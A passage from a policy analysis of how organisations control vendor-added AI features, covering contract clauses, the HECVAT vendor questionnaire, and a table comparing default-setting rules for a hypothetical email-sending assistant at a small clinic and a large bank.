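Contracts can cover vendors that offer no such policy, at least for customers with some bargaining power. Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025) offers wording that the state's agencies can adapt. One clause requires the vendor to report any generative AI it hasn't previously disclosed, and another requires it to stop using new AI that materially affects function, risk or performance until the agency approves. The vendor and the agency may disagree about which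 effects are material. Compliance may also depend on whether the vendor can switch the feature off for a single customer.

Robert Kirk, who described the broker-dealer's trouble, notes that a vendor can rename or remove a setting without breaking any agreement, while a promise in a contract continues to apply. Marks & Clerk suggests adding a right to leave if the vendor introduces AI the customer can't accept, though a firm with ten years of email stored with the vendor would find that right harder to use. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists model terms from the EU, Australia and the GovAI Coalition, which a small buyer can use instead of writing its own. It also warns that even a strict contract is no guarantee.

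Universities have a shared vendor questionnaire, the HECVAT, which EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes as a way to see a vendor's security, privacy, accessibility and compliance standards in one place. Version 4 added questions about AI, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). One is whether customers can disable AI features for the whole tenant or for individual users, according to HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*. A university could add its own questions about whether new features are on by default and whether features a customer has refused stay off after updates.

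A shared form saves vendors from answering the same questions for every university, but somebody still has to read the answers. EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), the notice for an online seminar, says reviewing them can take significant time and expertise. The answers also describe the product as it was when the vendor gave them, so a university would have to ask again when the product changes.

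### An assistant that sends email

Suppose the vendor of an office suite adds an assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send replies. Its customers include a clinic with ten staff, whose practice manager looks after the software between other jobs, and a large bank with a security team and a committee that approves AI. The table compares the six rules with a duty on the organisation to assess the assistant before using it. The costs are rough judgements because nobody appears to have measured them.

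| Rule | Clinic: who decides, and the cost | Bank: who decides, and the cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off until enabled | The manager; minutes to turn it on, or months without a useful tool | The committee; almost nothing extra | A "yes" from someone who hasn't checked what it can do |
| Active choice by a date | The manager, when a prompt appears; a few minutes | The committee; a rushed review if the date is close | Whether she understood the question |
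| On after 30 business days | The vendor, unless the manager reads the notice; no effort at first | The committee; staff time to track notices | At the clinic, probably the whole decision |
| Default depends on the feature | The manager, because the assistant can send email; minutes | The committee; some time checking the vendor's classification | Risky uses of features that start on |
| Off switch that survives updates | The vendor, until the manager finds the switch; minutes after that | The committee, once; less rechecking after updates | Everything the assistant did before she found it |
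| Risk information before activation | Whoever the default favours; an hour's reading | The committee; fewer questions to send the vendor | Risks that depend on the patients or clients |
| Assessment before use | The manager, in theory; days of work or a consultant's fee | The committee; work it probably does already | At the clinic, probably the assessment itself |

The bank gets much the same result under every rule because its committee decides each time, and the rule changes only how much checking the staff have to do. At the clinic, the rule can determine whether anyone decides at all. A rule on defaults therefore helps organisations like the clinic most, and it places little burden on the bank, which would have kept the assistant off until the committee had finished anyway.

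The default matters much less once the bank wants to use the assistant to tell customers that the bank has refused them a loan. Someone at the bank has to assess that use, whichever setting the vendor chooses. The clinic has uses like this too. If the assistant sends 50 emails a day and one in 1,000 contains another patient's details, the clinic will make that mistake about once every 20 working days. The manager can calculate this only if the vendor tells her the error rate, and only she knows whether the clinic sends test results by email.

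For this assistant, the rules work better together. It would be off by default, the vendor would disclose its error rate before anyone could turn it on, and a person would approve each message until the organisation chose otherwise. A duty to assess particular uses, such as sending test results, would then apply to both customers. The clinic would still struggle to do a full assessment alone. Marks & Clerk suggests that industry groups could negotiate AI terms for their members. Similarly, a professional body for clinics could assess the assistant once for everyone on the same plan, leaving each practice manager with fewer questions, all about her own clinic.
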